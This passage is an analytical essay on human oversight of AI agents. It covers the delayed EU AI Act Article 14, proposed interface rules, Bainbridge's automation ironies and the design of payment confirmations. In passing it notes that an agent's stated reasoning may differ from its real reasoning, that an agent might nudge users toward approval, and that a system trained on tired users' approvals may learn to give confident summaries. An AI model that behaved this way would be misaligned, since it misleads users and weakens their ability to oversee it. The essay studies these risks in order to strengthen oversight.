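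No agent has to comply with Article 14 yet. The July amendment postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. The stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies. Systems on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers update agents so often that many agents may lose this exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change.

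### Regulating agents through their interfaces

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that could also cover everyday agents. The researchers examined 22 systems, including Operator, Claude Code and Magentic-UI, and grouped their interface features into six patterns that a regulator could require.

| Pattern | What the user gets | A difficulty the researchers concede |
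|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step account of the work | The stated reasoning may not be the real reasoning, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Control transfer | Ways to interrupt the agent or take over | The software still has to deal with actions already under way |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive pages, such as a bank's, while the agent collects less information | People can watch without paying attention |
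| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it asks | Rules can be ambiguous, and an agent might nudge people towards approval |
| Editable memory | A way to see, correct and delete what the agent remembers | Developers could bury the controls in a settings menu |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in a sealed-off environment, and whether the seal is holding | A poor measure could make a broken sandbox look safe |

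Laws already regulate interfaces in other areas, for instance by requiring an unsubscribe option in marketing emails. Feng and colleagues argue that requiring a visible control also forces changes to the underlying software. A company can't offer a working "delete this memory" button unless its software can find and delete the memory.

Most of these features make agents easier to use, so developers already have reasons to build them. The researchers still want regulation, so that companies can't drop a feature for convenience or because it did badly in an A/B test. They would start by regulating features that developers have little incentive to provide, such as showing whether a sandbox is still secure. Payment confirmation would presumably be a low priority, since OpenAI's Wallet and Claude's browser agent already ask before purchases.

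Feng and colleagues want evaluators, such as government AI safety institutes and METR, to check that a required feature exists and works. They don't set out a test for payments, but one might have four parts:

1. The evaluator asks the agent to make 300 purchases from a dummy shop, then refuses or ignores every prompt. No payment should arrive. If none does, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for such purchases is below 1%.
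2. The shop raises its price after the user confirms. The agent should ask again.
3. The shop offers a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, and a room with nothing to pay now but a £90 cancellation fee. The agent should ask before accepting either.
4. Ordinary users book hotels with the agent, which sometimes picks the wrong night. The evaluator counts how many people notice at the prompt.

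The rule should be worded to cover any commitment to pay, because the free trial and the cancellation fee can both cost the user money without requiring an immediate payment.

Testing in the dummy shop can show that the software obeys the rule, but the trial with ordinary users is needed to find out whether the prompt gives people any real control. Feng and colleagues recommend testing how interface rules affect users in case the rules backfire, as they can with cookie banners that people click through just to reach the page.

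Rules about interfaces can also become outdated. If a law had required a person to approve every command Claude Code ran, Anthropic couldn't have switched to an automated check that stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in the company's experiment. A law requiring systems to stop a minimum share of dangerous actions would have allowed the change, but regulators would have had to agree on how to measure that share.

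### Bainbridge's ironies

A compulsory prompt helps only if the person answering it can judge the action. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make this harder, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers tended to see the operator as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. The operator was left with the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

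Both jobs depend on abilities that automation weakens. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without practice, so after years of watching an automated plant, an expert may perform like a novice when the automation fails. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades if the operator rarely uses it. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills.

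Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited experiments by Mackworth, published in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

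The half-hour limit applies only partly to AI agents. A hotel booking may take only eight minutes, and a coding agent often produces more than its user can read, so too little activity isn't the problem. The limit is more relevant to someone waiting for a rare mistake during an agent's seven-hour run. Bainbridge's point about context applies more widely. A user who gets a payment prompt during dinner, six hours after making the request, needs a reminder of what they asked for.

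Loss of skill probably matters less for personal purchases. Someone whose agent booked their last ten hotel stays still knows which night they need a room. But an office buyer who hasn't compared suppliers for two years may no longer notice that £900 is far too much for printer toner. The same prompt could therefore work well for the traveller and badly for the office buyer.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on supporting the overseer

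In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so they think people have to oversee it while it works. But the user is also trying to get a job done, and has to follow a fast stream of plans and actions while judging each request for approval. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because relying on the agent gradually weakens the critical thinking and expertise that oversight requires.

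They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, the system may learn to produce more confident summaries, which make the next user less likely to check.

This position paper offers no new experiment. It cites studies that found overreliance and weaker critical thinking, but gives no figures for how much ability people lose or how quickly. The feedback loop is plausible, though the paper presents it only as a possibility. The claim about lost skills is more convincing for people who supervise agents all day than for someone who uses one to book a few trips a year.

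They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that authorising an agent's actions demands more of people than evaluating search results. The distinction is fair, but people may still adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than beginners, perhaps because they have learned where to look, though Anthropic's usage data can't confirm that explanation.

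Their proposed remedies include changes to the software and changes to how organisations work. Several could apply to payments:

| Measure | Applied to payments | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view first | The user enters the night and the maximum price before the agent searches | They may not know what they want yet |
| Ask for a reason | The prompt asks, "What are you assuming about this purchase?" | Tedious for a £3 bus fare |
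| Review in batches | The user checks the day's purchases together | A hotel room may sell out in the meantime |
| Plant known errors | The software occasionally shows a fake booking for the wrong night | It wastes time and may damage trust |
| Separate the roles | Someone who doesn't benefit from a purchase approves it | Impractical outside organisations |
| Practise without AI | An office buyer compares suppliers by hand every few weeks | It gives up some of the time saved |

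The proposals also include breaks, rotating people between tasks, training, and removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking. An organisation could track whether people are spending less time on each review while approving just as much. Proponents acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well on the measure.

Asking users to record what they want before they see the agent's choice seems to be the best of these proposals for payments. It takes a few seconds, and the software can later compare the booking with what the user entered. If the user typed "Wednesday, up to £120" and the agent chose Thursday, the approval prompt can show the mismatch at the top. The user can then notice it without having to remember the request, even if the agent describes the hotel confidently.

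Planting errors is a more doubtful proposal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest doing this to check whether people are still paying attention, and giving a break or retraining to those who miss too many. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling people immediately after a planted error that it was a test might reduce this problem.

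Planted errors also measure attention well only when someone answers many prompts. If one prompt in 50 is fake, an office buyer who approves 200 payments a day sees four fakes a day, enough to show a decline in attention within a few weeks. A traveller who approves ten payments a month sees one fake every five months, which is too few to show much.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, all of which can worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For example, people could end up answering a compulsory question about assumptions with the same few words every time.

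### When an approval adds work but no control

Requiring more human involvement can make results worse. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when operators had a computer's help. They made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action in a long task "impossible by construction".

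A payment rule is less demanding because most tasks involve few payments, but it can still produce too many prompts. Suppose an agent makes 40 payments a month for its user, 36 of them small, such as bus fares, and one payment in 100 is wrong. A small mistake takes two minutes to sort out, a large one takes an hour, and each prompt takes ten seconds. Assume the user catches 90% of mistakes when prompts are rare but only 50% when every bus fare needs approval.

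| | Confirm every payment | Confirm only the four large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on prompts each month | 400 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Average repair time avoided | 94 seconds | 130 seconds |

In this example, the stricter rule takes ten times as long and prevents less harm. Even if the user stayed equally attentive, the 36 extra prompts would take 360 seconds and save only about 39 seconds of repairs. These figures are invented, and they leave out the money spent and the user's wish to decide how to spend it. Somebody on a tight budget might reasonably want to approve every bus fare.

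Software can take over some of the checking. Bainbridge pointed out that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so a person can't usefully check each decision in real time. Software can compare the final price with the advertised one, spot a duplicate charge and enforce a spending limit, but it can't detect that the traveller has just decided to stay with a friend instead. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend automating checks that don't require human judgement, so the disagreement is mostly about how many do.

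Automated checks can fail too, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm stopped working. For payments, the card company's record would be a second source. A monthly list from that record of payments the agent made without asking would let the user find mistakes the software missed.

A better payment rule would require the user to confirm any payment above a limit they can change, and would separately cap the total of smaller payments. Without the cap, an agent could spend £300 in ten payments of £30 without asking. The confirmation prompt would show the seller, the item, the date, the full cost and the refund terms, starting with anything that differs from the request. If any of these changed after the user confirmed, the software would have to ask again.

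The initial limit would matter a lot, because many people never change a default. A company that earns a fee on each purchase might set it at £500, while a cautious regulator might set it at zero, which would bring back prompts for purchases as small as a bus fare. A trial in which people spent their own money could compare several limits by counting unwanted purchases and the minutes people spend answering prompts.
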